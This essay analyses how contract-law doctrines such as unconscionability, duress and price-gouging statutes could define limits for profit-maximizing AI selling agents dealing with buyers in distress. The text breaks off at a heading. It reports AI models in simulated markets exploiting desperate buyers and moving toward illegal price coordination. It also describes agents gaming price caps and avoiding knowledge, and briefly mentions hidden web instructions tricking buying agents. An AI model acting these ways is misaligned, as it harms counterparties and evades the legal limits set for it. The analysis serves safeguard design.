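# Using the law against exploiting distress to specify what AI agents must not do

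## The problem and the legal doctrines in brief

Contract law mostly lets adults make whatever bargains they like, and courts enforce those bargains even when one side did badly. But a court may refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract, a party may escape a promise made under a wrongful threat, and most American states limit what sellers can charge for necessities after a disaster. These exceptions usually protect people in distress, meaning an urgent need or a weakened position that leaves someone few good alternatives to a deal. The wrong is exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of that distress, even when the deal leaves the person better off than no deal.

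Lawmakers wrote the limits on exploiting distress with human merchants, lenders and landlords in mind. AI agents now do some of these people's bargaining and price-setting, acting for a principal (the person or firm the agent represents) against a counterparty (the other side of the deal). An optimizing agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps to maximize a set objective, such as profit. If its job is selling, it will charge more to a buyer it classifies as desperate, unless a constraint in its design prevents this. The old legal limits are an obvious source for that constraint.

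### The pump and the flooding basement

Suppose a selling agent has the only water pump available tonight. The pump cost $300. An ordinary buyer, who wants it for a garden pond, would pay at most $450. A buyer with a flooding basement would pay up to $1,500. Each maximum is that buyer's reservation price, the worst price a party would accept before walking away. The agent doesn't know which kind of buyer is calling, and it quotes a single take-it-or-leave-it price.

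A quote of $450 sells to either buyer and earns $150. A quote of $1,500 earns $1,200 if the buyer is desperate and nothing otherwise, because the pond owner won't buy at that price. Any price in between also loses the pond owner and earns less from the desperate buyer. If the agent assigns probability *p* to a flooding basement, the high quote earns $1,200*p* on average, which is more than $150 whenever *p* is above 12.5%. At a probability of 90%, it earns $1,080 on average.

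In general, the threshold is (ordinary reservation price − cost) ÷ (desperate reservation price − cost). It falls as the buyer's distress gets worse, so weaker evidence is enough to make the gamble profitable. If the flooded buyer would pay $3,000, a belief of 5.6% is enough.

A little evidence is also enough to raise the quote in the original example. Suppose one caller in ten has a flooding basement. With no other information, the agent quotes everyone $450. If it then gets a clue that is only 1.3 times as common among flooded callers as among the rest, perhaps a call after ten at night, its estimate of the chance of a flood rises from 10% to about 12.6%, and the quote more than triples.

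The agent can produce this result without being programmed to be malicious. Distress isn't part of its objective and only raises the buyer's reservation price, so the agent would treat a rich pond enthusiast with the same reservation price the same way. Stone (2024), in *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*, traces bargaining power to what happens if there is no deal, which economists call the disagreement point. Without the pump, one buyer has a stagnant pond and the other has a ruined basement. The more a party stands to gain over having no deal, the more the other side can extract. Stone quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who wrote in *Lloyds Bank v. Bundy* that the stronger party may be "unconscious of the distress he is bringing to the other", a description that fits a pure profit maximizer fairly well.

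All of this depends on the agent being able to guess reservation prices, and language models can be good at it. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested this by having one model shop for headphones on behalf of a described consumer, then asking a second model to estimate from the transcript the most that consumer would pay. The descriptions contained no dollar figures, yet the guesses tracked the intended maximums almost one for one (a slope of 1.00), with an average error of $48 on a range from $50 to $500. Deleting every phrase that gave away the consumer's job or lifestyle lowered the slope only to 0.93. The buyer was itself a model, and headphones are not an emergency, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a person calling about a flood at home. But a person in that position will often tell the agent that it is an emergency. In simulated businesses, models have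 already exploited distress, as when a Claude model, according to Futurism, sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup.

A flooded buyer who accepts the $1,500 quote is no worse off than with no pump. Stone points out that, on a purely economic view, there is nothing objectionable even about a deal in which the owner of a sinking ship pays a rescuer the full value of the ship, cargo and lives on board. That view gets weaker once it accounts for what people do beforehand, because shipowners who fear extortionate rescuers may overspend on safety equipment. The high quote also prevents some trades. If the seller is 90% sure that a caller is flooded, one caller in ten is a pond owner who would have paid $450 and goes without. Most people, though, would object mainly to how the seller treated the buyer. Dagan and Dorfman (2022), in *Precontractual Justice*, focus on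 that objection. They argue that parties to a contract owe each other respect as self-determining and substantively equal people, and that the law on harsh circumstances and vulnerability is best understood as setting a minimum standard for that relationship.

### Three doctrines

A designer who agrees that the agent should stop short of $1,500 still has to decide where it should stop, and for which buyers. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue for taking such answers from law. Legal rules ideally come from public and accountable institutions, whereas a company writes its own model policies. In one version of their proposal, an AI system would follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, even if those rules don't bind the system itself. They present this as a minimum for good behavior and concede that concepts built around human minds,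 especially intent, may suit AI systems poorly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the broader concern that law developed by and for humans may be ineffective or inappropriate for agents far more capable than humans, though the pump seller doesn't need superhuman ability, only a decent guess about who is calling.

**Unconscionability** is the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a bargain made unfairly, on grossly unfair terms, or both. The disadvantaged party typically invokes it when the other side sues for the money. For sales of goods, American states have enacted versions of one model provision. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-302* shows the usual wording, which allows a court that finds a contract or clause was unconscionable when made to refuse to enforce the contract, drop the clause, or limit its effect. The 2-302 wording does not define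 unconscionability. The official comment, which the D.C. Council prints alongside its own code, describes the aim as preventing "oppression and unfair surprise", and adds that the section is not meant to disturb the allocation of risks that results from superior bargaining power. In the best-known case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), the court looked for both an absence of meaningful choice and terms unreasonably favorable to the other party, which lawyers call the procedural and substantive halves of the test. The doctrine works only as a defense. According to the *Sales and Leases Outline*, courts generally hold that they cannot award damages for using an unconscionable term, so the doctrine is little help to a buyer who has already paid $1,500 in cash.

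**Duress** lets a party escape a contract made under a wrongful threat. The victim has to show that the threat was improper, that there was no reasonable alternative, and that the threat produced the agreement. The contract is then voidable, so the victim may cancel it or let it stand. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) gives the example of a supplier who threatens to hold up necessary goods unless the buyer pays more than the contract price; there is no duress if the buyer could get identical supplies elsewhere. Our flooded buyer can't, so the lack of a reasonable alternative looks easy to show. The threat is harder to show because the agent didn't cause the flood. As Dagan and Dorfman explain, courts still require the stronger party to bear some responsibility for the other's distress, and merely exploiting distress that already exists does not count.

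**Price gouging** means raising prices of needed goods beyond a legal limit during an emergency. There is no general federal ban, but Purdue Global Law School's *Price Gouging vs Market Response* counts 39 states with statutes or regulations against it, plus the District of Columbia and four territories. Public officials do much of the enforcement. In California, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*, the Attorney General, local prosecutors and private individuals can all bring actions. They must show a declared emergency, a covered good or service, and a price more than 10% above what the seller charged before. The seller can defend a bigger increase by proving higher costs. Penalties include up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $10,000, civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and mandatory restitution. The statute, as published by FindLaw, covers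 "goods or services used for emergency cleanup", which seems to include a pump for floodwater. If our seller charged $450 the day before the declaration, the cap tonight is $495. A seller who only started stocking pumps after the declaration may charge at most 50% over cost, or $450 for a pump that cost $300.

California's price cap does not apply when a burst pipe causes the flood and no official has declared an emergency. If the agent also hasn't made the kind of threat that courts treat as duress, the buyer is left with unconscionability, the vaguest of the doctrines.

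### Rules, standards and advance instructions

Price-gouging laws can be rules, which fix in advance what is illegal, or standards, which leave that to later judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Gasoline Price Increases* (2026) contrasts California's 10% cap on price increases, a rule, with New York's ban on "unconscionably excessive" prices, a standard. In New York, a gross disparity with earlier prices counts as initial evidence of a violation, and a court makes the final decision.

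Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the judge who later applies them. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. An agent that quotes thousands of prices a day would incur the cost of applying a standard thousands of times, so this argument tends to favor rules for agents. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law, since a rule can be as detailed as its author likes. Human shopkeepers would never master a forty-page rule on pump prices, but software might, which would remove one of the usual reasons for keeping rules simple.

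Courts have long known that rules in this area are hard to write, and they still are. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a tobacco buyer learned that a war was over, kept quiet about it, and bought at the depressed wartime price. The US Supreme Court declined to impose a duty to tell the seller because, Chief Justice Marshall explained, such a duty would be hard to keep "within proper limits". Dagan and Dorfman take this worry seriously and think it explains why judges tend to announce vague standards in this field while legislatures and regulators set clear rules. In the *Williams* case, for example, reformers kept unconscionability as a defense for poor borrowers but also pushed for statutes with clear limits for installment sellers.

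An agent needs its answer at a different moment from a court. A court applying unconscionability works backwards. The contract exists, someone has objected to it, and both sides get a chance to present evidence about its setting, purpose and effect. The judge must assess the deal as things stood when the parties made it, but learns how things stood from material that turns up later: photographs of the basement, the seller's invoices, prices at other shops. The agent has a voice on the phone and a probability. It also makes quotes that no judge reviewing contracts will ever see, because the pond owner who hears $1,500 and hangs up has no contract to complain about. (California's statute does better on this point, since it forbids offering to sell above the cap as well as selling.)

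Court remedies are also a weak deterrent for an agent that maximizes profit. Dagan and Dorfman warn that sophisticated parties may read legal norms as a list of prices for particular behaviors, an image they take from Oliver Wendell Holmes. Suppose the agent is certain the buyer is desperate and quotes $1,500, knowing that a court will at worst cut the price to $450. If the buyer sues and wins, the seller still makes $150, the same as if it had quoted $450. If the buyer doesn't sue, the seller makes $1,200. Legal costs aside, the high quote never earns less than the lower one. California's maximum civil penalty of $2,500 helps, but it isn't always enough. Even if enforcement means restitution down to the $495 cap plus that penalty, gouging earns more on average than quoting $495 when the chance of enforcement is below about 29%, ignoring criminal liability. An agent told to maximize profit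 net of legal penalties would therefore still gouge wherever enforcement is patchy.

### What a usable specification has to do

The question is whether these doctrines are enough to write a prohibition that an optimizing agent can follow. A usable specification must meet three requirements.

A rule for an AI agent must identify the forbidden conduct before the deal. "Do not charge unconscionable prices" doesn't do this, because a judge decides what was unconscionable afterwards. The agent has to know, while the caller waits, whether $495, $700 or $1,500 is allowed.

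The specification must also be based on what the agent can know. A ban on overcharging people with flooding basements is little use to a seller that can't see the basement. The specification has to define what the agent may do when it thinks there is a 15% chance the basement is flooding and when it thinks there is a 90% chance, and the two cases may well need different rules.

Finally, it must hold up when the agent optimizes against it. If the price of the pump is capped, an agent maximizing profit has a strong incentive to charge $1,000 for delivery that night instead. Human sellers find such gaps too. The California Attorney General tells landlords that they cannot justify an unlawful rent increase by adding gardening or shortening the lease, and the statute makes it a separate offense to evict a tenant and re-let the home at a rent the cap would have barred. An agent may also cross a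 legal limit that it has identified. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in one simulated market, the model recognized that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law and later moved toward similar coordination anyway.

These requirements are hard to meet together. A percentage cap does well on the first two, since the agent needs little more than an old price list and a calendar of declared emergencies. But a cap also lets an optimizer raise prices exactly to the limit, and it doesn't protect the buyer with the burst pipe. A standard can protect that buyer, and its vagueness makes it harder to game but also harder to obey.

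## Deciding who counts as in distress

A prohibition on exploiting distress has to define whom it protects. Legal systems have written several definitions, and they disagree about what makes a person weak. Some tests depend on whether the person could get what they need elsewhere. Others depend on whether trouble has damaged their ability to judge what is good for them. The buyer with the flooding basement may have no other options but still think clearly. If so, an agent would count them as in distress under the first kind of test but not the second.

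### Nowhere else to go

The American duress rule is the clearest test based on the victim's options. Under Section 175 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, the test is whether the threat "leaves the victim no reasonable alternative". The official commentary treats this as a practical matter, so a right to sue doesn't count as an alternative if it won't give the victim effective relief.

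In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a leading New York case, Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy and Austin supplied some of the gear parts. Austin stopped deliveries and demanded higher prices and a bigger share of the next order. Loral approached ten other gear manufacturers, found that none could deliver in time, and gave in. The court found duress because Loral could not have got the gears elsewhere before the Navy's deadline, and it did not need to decide whether Loral's managers were frightened or confused.

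Several codes protect people in need even when, as with the pump, nobody has made a wrongful threat:

- Section 138(2) of the German Civil Code voids a deal in which one side obtains a clearly disproportionate benefit by exploiting the other's "predicament, inexperience, lack of sound judgement or considerable weakness of will".
- Article 151 of the Chinese Civil Code lets a court revoke an obviously unfair transaction when one party took advantage of the other's "desperate situation" or inability to judge.
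- Article 3.2.7 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a non-binding set of rules for international commercial contracts, covers excessive advantages. One factor is whether a party took unfair advantage of the other's "dependence, economic distress or urgent needs".

All three list need separately from poor judgment, so a clear-headed person in trouble can qualify. The German word for a predicament, *Zwangslage*, also appears in the criminal offense of usury. One of the closest cases to a flooding basement is a 2020 case about overpriced locksmiths, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that people locked out of their homes are in a *Zwangslage*.

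Canadian law reaches a similar result through the doctrine of unconscionability. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. His standard contract sent disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands, with up-front fees of US$14,500, most of his annual income. In *Uber Technologies v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada struck out the clause because it combined inequality of bargaining power with an improvident bargain. *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*, by Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, quotes the majority's definition of the weaker party as someone whose circumstances impair their ability to freely enter or negotiate a contract, compromise their ability to understand its terms, or both. The majority gave rescue at sea as the classic case of necessity. Justice Brown, who agreed with the result for different reasons, objected that the majority had drastically widened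 the doctrine while giving little guidance on how to apply it.

### Unable to judge

Australian equity, the judge-made law that softens strict legal rules, starts from the person's judgment. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), a couple guaranteed an overdraft for their son's company and mortgaged their property to support the guarantee. They were Italian immigrants in their 70s with limited English and little formal education, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Unconscionability*. The bank manager brought the papers to their home but did not explain them, according to Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers adds that the couple had no independent advice and wrongly believed their liability was limited to $50,000.

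The High Court set the guarantee aside. Justice Mason explained that the couple were at a "special disadvantage", meaning a condition or circumstance that seriously affects a person's ability to judge their own best interests. Even on these facts, Bigwood and colleagues note, only three of the five judges granted relief on this ground. Chief Justice Gibbs thought the couple were under no special disadvantage and ruled for them because the bank had failed to disclose important facts, while Justice Dawson would have refused them any relief.

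Unlike the Amadios, Ms Thorne understood what she was signing in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a High Court of Australia case. She was 36, had no substantial assets, and had moved to Australia to marry Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. She first saw the terms of a prenuptial agreement ten days before the wedding, when her family had already flown in and her dress had been made. She would get nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without children. Mr Kennedy had told her that there would be no wedding unless she signed. Her own lawyer urged her not to, and she understood the advice to be that this was the worst such agreement the lawyer had ever seen. She signed anyway, and signed a near-identical agreement after the wedding.

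All seven judges held that Mr Kennedy had acted unconscionably. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) reads *Thorne* as part of an expansion of special disadvantage to cover emotional dependence. But much of the evidence was about Ms Thorne's options. The trial judge found that, without the relationship, she would have "No job, no visa, no home, no place, no community". The court still had to decide what those facts showed about her ability to protect her own interests.

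English courts first used a cruder test, which protected the "poor and ignorant". In *Cresswell v Potter* (1968), Justice Megarry updated this to members of the "lower income group" who were "less highly educated". The claimant, a telephonist, had signed away her share of the family home during a divorce and received only an indemnity against the mortgage in return. The judge accepted that her job took skill but thought she could still be ignorant about property documents, so whether someone was "ignorant" depended on the transaction. She also had to show that she had given up her share at a considerable undervalue and without independent advice.

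*Alec Lobb v Total Oil* set out a different test. As Cheong and Zou summarize it, one party must be at a serious disadvantage, the other must exploit that in a morally culpable way, and the resulting transaction must be "overreaching and oppressive". The claimant, a garage company in serious financial trouble, leased its site to its petrol supplier for £35,000 and took a shorter lease back. It badly needed the cash, but it had its own legal advice, and the courts refused to find the bargain unconscionable. On appeal, Lord Justice Dillon said that anyone who urgently needs a loan usually has to accept the lender's terms or go without.

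Singapore's Court of Appeal sought an even narrower test in *BOM v BOK*. A man grieving for his mother had signed a deed putting all his assets in trust for his infant son. His wife, a lawyer, had presented it to him. The court set the deed aside, and required claimants to show a physical, mental or emotional "infirmity" grave enough to acutely affect their ability to look after their own interests. It rejected the Australian approach as too subjective. Cheong and Zou report Rick Bigwood's reply that Australian courts actually apply *Amadio* more narrowly than Singapore's test. They also cite five later Singapore cases in which claimants tried and failed to prove unconscionability.

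Cheong and Zou would extend special disadvantage to people who deal with opaque AI systems and can't understand or challenge the results. That could help someone with a confusing insurance policy, but it does little for the pump buyer, who understands the $1,500 price.

### Why a weak hand is usually not enough

The High Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* (2003) is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with protecting the pump buyer. Mr and Mrs Roberts ran a fish and chip shop in a shopping centre. Their lease was running out, they had no right to renew it, and a buyer had offered $65,500 for the business if a lease came with it. Their daughter was seriously ill, and her treatment was expensive. The landlords agreed to a new lease on condition that the couple drop their claims over past charges. Mrs Roberts put those claims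 at about $50,000, although a later settlement would have paid them less than $2,800.

The trial judge in the Federal Court of Australia ruled against the landlords, who had known how vulnerable the couple were. The High Court ruled for the landlords by four to one. Chief Justice Gleeson wrote that the couple could judge their interests well enough and merely suffered from "a lack of ability to get their own way".

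Poverty can likewise help to prove special disadvantage, but it is not enough on its own. A much-quoted list of disadvantages from an earlier Australian case, *Blomley v Ryan*, begins with "poverty or need of any kind". But another judge in that case tied financial need to its effect on a person's ability to protect their own interests.

There are good reasons for this limit. Gleeson pointed out that many and perhaps most contracts are between parties of unequal power, so a prohibition triggered by inequality would apply almost everywhere. He also noticed that it could encourage stronger parties to refuse to deal. The landlords were free to refuse a new lease. If offering one on harsh terms was unlawful, a careful lawyer would tell them to refuse, and the Robertses would lose the sale of their business. An AI seller could do the same on every call by hanging up whenever its estimate of distress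 got too high. A wider definition may not even help the poor as a group. Dagan and Dorfman, who support protecting weaker parties, concede that many contract rules meant to promote justice probably leave the distribution of wealth unchanged or even make it more unequal.

The limit leaves out people whose need is obvious. A homeowner who works out that $1,500 is cheaper than a ruined basement has reasoned correctly, but under a judgment test, that correct reasoning counts against them. Duress law doesn't have this problem. The judges in *Thorne* quoted Justice Holmes's remark that a person under duress always has an interest in choosing "the lesser of two evils", which doesn't make it any less duress.

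Dagan and Dorfman go further and defend a modest duty to rescue in contract law. They borrow the idea from Melvin Eisenberg, who describes it as a duty to take reasonable, low-cost and low-risk action that prevents a major loss to someone else. Selling the pump at the ordinary price of $450 fits that description, since the seller still makes $150. They reject Richard Epstein's libertarian view, under which the buyer's predicament would be legally irrelevant unless the seller's pressure is a crime, a tort or a breach of a specific statute.

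For an AI agent, the case for covering urgent need seems stronger, provided the definition stays narrow. A rule can cover the urgent need for a particular thing after a flood without covering poverty, which affects every transaction a person makes. The rule can address the refusal problem directly by also forbidding the agent to turn people away because it thinks they are in distress. Bigwood and colleagues describe equity similarly, as leaving the stronger party free to deal with the weaker one, but under extra constraints.

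### The pump buyer under each test

Suppose the flooded buyer is a competent adult, the water is rising, and nobody else can supply a pump tonight. The table covers only whether the buyer is weak enough to qualify, not the seller's conduct or how high the price is.

| Test | Does the flooded buyer qualify? |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative (Restatement) | Yes, if no other pump or plumber can arrive in time |
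| Predicament (German code) | Very likely, by comparison with the locksmith case |
| Desperate situation (Chinese code) | Arguable; a flooded store room may not be desperate enough |
| Urgent needs (UNIDROIT) | Yes for a restaurant, but the Principles aren't written for consumers |
| Inequality of bargaining power (*Uber v Heller*) | Probably, as a case of necessity |
| Special disadvantage (*Amadio*, *Thorne*) | Probably not, unless panic or something else impairs judgment |
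| Poor and ignorant (*Cresswell*) | Only if the buyer happens to be both |
| Serious disadvantage (*Alec Lobb*) | Uncertain; urgent need of money didn't save the garage |
| Infirmity (*BOM v BOK*) | No |

A designer who copied Singapore's test would leave this buyer unprotected. "No reasonable alternative" is the better starting point for the pump seller, because the agent can check at least part of it.

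### From a verdict to a probability

A court can find that someone was at a disadvantage without giving a formula that others could copy. In *Thorne*, the trial judge relied on six matters, including Ms Thorne's finances, her immigration status and the publicity of the wedding. An appeal court complained that it couldn't tell which of them were fundamental. The High Court of Australia replied that a judge need not weight such factors, and perhaps may not, because they affect one another and assessing someone's will-power is not an exercise in "mathematical precision".

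The agent estimates the probability that each caller is in distress and updates it as they talk. Treating callers as distressed only when that probability passes 50%, the usual civil standard of proof, would let the agent exploit many people who are in distress. Suppose 100 callers each have a 30% chance of having a flooded basement. None of them counts as distressed, so the agent is free to quote all of them $1,500. The 70 pond owners hang up and the 30 flooded callers pay. The seller makes $36,000, all of it from people in distress, compared with $15,000 if it had quoted everyone $450.

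The agent's estimates were perfectly accurate in this example, but it checked whether *this caller* was probably in distress when it should have checked whether *a caller who accepts this price* probably was. At $1,500, every caller who accepts is in distress. If another five of the 100 callers were rich pond enthusiasts willing to pay that much, 30 of the 35 who accept, or about 86%, would still be in distress. So the agent has to apply the definition of distress to each possible quote as well as to each caller.

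Reservation price, which the agent is already estimating, is an unreliable measure of distress because it reflects wealth as well as need. A poor homeowner who can raise only $600 would look less distressed than a rich one who can pay $1,500, even with the same flooding in the same kind of basement.

Whether a buyer has a reasonable alternative depends partly on what is for sale at that moment. When the hardware store closes at nine, a buyer may lose the only one. An agent can search other sellers' stock faster than Loral could phone gear makers, but it may miss a neighbor with a spare pump. Price matters too. If five sellers run similar agents and all quote $1,500, the buyer still has no reasonable alternative. The definition therefore has to count another pump as a reasonable alternative only if it would arrive before serious damage and cost something like the ordinary price.

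An optimizing agent might also change the buyer's alternatives. It could keep the caller talking until the hardware store closes, or buy the store's last pumps that afternoon. The judges in *Thorne* held it against Mr Kennedy that he had created the urgency himself. An agent's specification should likewise define the buyer's alternatives as those the buyer would have had without the seller's interference.

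Some buyers will lie about being in distress. If flooded buyers pay no more than $450, a pond enthusiast willing to pay $1,500 can save $1,050 by inventing a flood. Courts can test such claims with documents and cross-examination, and a trial judge sees the parties in person. The agent could ask for a photograph, but image generators can make a convincing one, and the request delays people whose basements really are filling up. It's better to limit what buyers can gain by lying. If protection only removes the markup for distress, an ordinary pond owner gains nothing by lying, and the seller still makes its usual $150 on anyone who fools it. A special discount for distressed buyers would give every pond owner a reason to lie.

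### When the buyer is an AI agent

The call may also come from an AI agent that is shopping for the homeowner. The need that counts should be that of the agent's principal, the homeowner, who will suffer the loss if there is no deal. Courts already look past whoever does the negotiating. Loral was a company, and the company's position was what mattered. Courts have looked past software too. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price, the majority examined what the programmers knew, as Cheong and Zou explain. That case was about the law of mistake, but the same approach works for need.

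Firms are a slightly harder case, because Dagan and Dorfman leave contracts between two corporations outside their theory, while the UNIDROIT Principles were written for commercial parties. A restaurant that needs a pump for its flooded kitchen has an urgent need in the ordinary sense. Covering both firms and individuals is also simpler, since the pump seller often can't tell whether a buying agent represents a restaurant or a family.

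Tests based on judgment are harder to apply. A buying agent doesn't panic, so a seller might argue that the agent's principal was never at a disadvantage. *Thorne* suggests that calm judgment doesn't remove the disadvantage when there is no reasonable alternative. Ms Thorne had a calm and competent adviser who couldn't give her a visa or a home, and a calm buying agent likewise can't produce a second pump. But the agent may be able to search every seller in the region in seconds, in which case its principal may have a reasonable alternative that a person with a phone would have missed.

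A buying agent can also be vulnerable when its principal isn't. Instructions hidden in a web page might trick it into paying $1,500 for a pond pump. This kind of trick needs its own prohibition, because the principal was never in distress. The European Law Institute has proposed a rule against designing online interfaces in ways that impair a digital assistant's ability to do its job.

Signs of urgency are also weaker evidence of distress when they come from software. A buying agent can easily claim an emergency to thousands of sellers, and it may press for an answer by midnight only because someone typed a deadline into its instructions. The pump seller should give such signals less weight when estimating whether there is a flood, but it can't safely ignore them, because some of those agents will be acting for people whose basements are flooded.

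## Deciding what the agent must know or intend

Someone who charges $1,500 for a pump without realizing that the buyer's basement is flooding hasn't knowingly exploited anyone. Most legal tests for exploitation therefore include a mental element, which requires that the stronger party knew about the weakness, should have known about it, or set out to use it. Judges developed these ideas for people such as bank managers, whose thoughts they could infer from words and actions. The ideas are harder to apply to software, as two versions of the pump seller show.

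The estimating seller calculates and stores the probability that a caller has a flooded basement. It quotes $1,500 whenever that probability exceeds 12.5%, the threshold above which that quote is more profitable on average. The trained seller stores no such probability. Its developer rewarded it for profit over millions of practice calls, and it learned to quote higher prices when callers speak in short sentences or call late at night. Its code, instructions and records contain no reference to distress, yet the two sellers may quote identical prices on identical calls.

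### Knowing, not wanting to know, and failing to realize

Actual knowledge means a party was aware of a fact. Wilful ignorance means it deliberately ignored an obvious fact, which courts treat as actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge means a reasonable person in its position would have known the fact, even if the party didn't. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal explained all three and added that a court may find actual knowledge if it thinks the party was "probably aware" of the fact.

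That phrase is easy to misread when the party is an agent that stores probabilities, because the court is judging how likely it is that the party knew of a flood, while the estimating seller stores how likely it is that there is one. A judge who reads the seller's log can be certain that the seller put the chance of a flood at 13% and must still decide whether that amounts to knowing. In ordinary English it doesn't, since 87 out of 100 callers with that score have dry basements.

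*Amadio*, the Australian case on special disadvantage, seemed to offer a looser test. Justice Mason wrote that it was enough for the stronger party to be "aware of the possibility" of the other's disadvantage. An agent that assigns every caller a probability of being at a disadvantage is aware of that possibility on every call, so the test, taken literally, would cover every sale it makes. The High Court of Australia rejected that reading in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013).

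Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's Melbourne casino between June 2005 and August 2006. He had excluded himself from the casino in 1995, and Crown knew that a psychologist had later treated him for a gambling problem. Crown wanted a professional report before letting him back. The psychologist who had treated him declined to clear him, and another wrote that she could not assess whether he was suitable for readmission. Crown readmitted him anyway. His lawyers argued at trial that Crown had lured him with rebates on his losses and trips on its corporate jet.

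All seven judges ruled for the casino. They thought Kakavas could have chosen to stay away, so his urge to gamble was not a special disadvantage. They also held that constructive knowledge would not have been enough. They explained that Mason had been describing wilful ignorance, because the bank's officer in *Amadio* could hardly have missed the couple's confusion. They required "proof of a predatory state of mind" and said that indifference to the other party's interests did not meet that standard.

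Neither pump seller could ever fail that test, because a profit maximizer is indifferent by design. But the requirement may not last. Cheong and Zou report that several commentators have criticized it, and that the court has neither endorsed nor explained it in later decisions, including *Thorne v Kennedy*. Other countries have different requirements. An English court has described the wrong as "knowingly" taking advantage, whereas Singapore's *BOM v BOK* also covers an infirmity that ought to have been evident.

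The judges in *Kakavas* had good reasons to be wary of constructive knowledge. The related idea of constructive notice comes from property disputes, where buyers of land are expected to make the usual searches, but there are no usual searches for a stranger's weaknesses. Kakavas was a confident salesman who had assured Crown that his troubles were over, and the judges doubted that he would have cooperated with an inquiry. They also thought that high rollers were entitled to keep their motives private. A pump seller that had to investigate every caller would be slow and intrusive. This is a reason not to make the agent search for evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence the agent already has.

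A rule based on actual knowledge also rewards an agent for not finding out whether a buyer is in distress. Suppose the agent may charge at most $450 to a buyer it *knows* is flooded, and callers would answer truthfully if asked. If it asks, it sells to everyone at $450 and earns $150 per call. If it doesn't ask and quotes everyone $1,500, it averages more than $150 per call whenever the chance of a flood is above 12.5%, so not asking is more profitable in exactly the cases where exploitation is.

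Without the rule, the agent would earn more by asking callers whether they have a flood. At a 13% chance of a flood, sorting callers correctly would earn it an average of $286.50 per call, compared with $156 for quoting everyone $1,500. The rule removes the profit from asking, but the agent can still profit by quoting everyone $1,500 on a guess. Wilful ignorance is supposed to close this gap, but it covers people who ignore the obvious, and a flood isn't obvious when its chance is 13%.

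### Looking for the programmer's state of mind

If software has no state of mind, a court can look for a person who does. The judges did this in *Quoine*, a case about mistake whose outcome depended partly on what one side knew about the other's error.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the buy and sell orders that kept it liquid. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. B2C2, a trading firm, used software written mostly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange had too few orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04. With so few orders left, Quoine's system calculated that two customers trading with borrowed funds were short of collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at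 the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

No human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The majority therefore examined whether, between writing the program and the trades, Boonen knew or should have known that his price "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They upheld the trial judge's finding that he wasn't acting to take advantage of a mistake. His decision was opportunistic but not sinister, since the fallback kept the software running and protected B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price.

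The majority's question fits the estimating seller well if "distress" replaces "a mistake". Its programmer can know that only flooded buyers will accept $1,500 without knowing which callers they are. The programmer chose the formula and can work out what kind of buyer will accept, so it doesn't matter that the agent's belief about any one caller is only 13%. The words "only ever" are too strict, though. One rich pond owner among a thousand flooded buyers would give the programmer a defense, so a usable version would have to say "mostly".

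The trained seller is a much harder case. The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, and that it could not develop its own responses. A trained network can be deterministic and still have learned a response that nobody chose. The developer of the trained seller chose a reward and some practice calls, and might honestly not know why a particular caller was quoted $1,500. Cheong and Zou find that developers may not foresee what a model will learn, the firms that deploy it often can't inspect it, and customers see only the result. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop once courts had to deal with a computer that had "a mind of its own".

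Part of the majority's approach still works for learned behavior. The majority also counted what the person *running* the software learned before the contract was made. If a pump company studies its sales, finds that flooded callers pay three times as much, and leaves the seller running, it has the relevant knowledge from then on. But this gives the company, like its agent, an incentive to avoid finding out.

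Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. This was easy to answer because Boonen had emailed Quoine early the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that traders who use them should not be able to keep a windfall that anyone would recognize at once as an error.

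His test would treat both pump sellers alike, because it doesn't depend on how the software arrived at its price. A reviewer could listen to a recording of the call and decide whether a reasonable human seller would have realized that the caller was in trouble. But in the case Mance heard, the error was so large that it had only one explanation, and the trades could be reversed without harming anyone. Many calls to a pump seller will be ambiguous, and a reviewer who already knows that the basement flooded may think the clues were more obvious than they were.

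### Intention in the system

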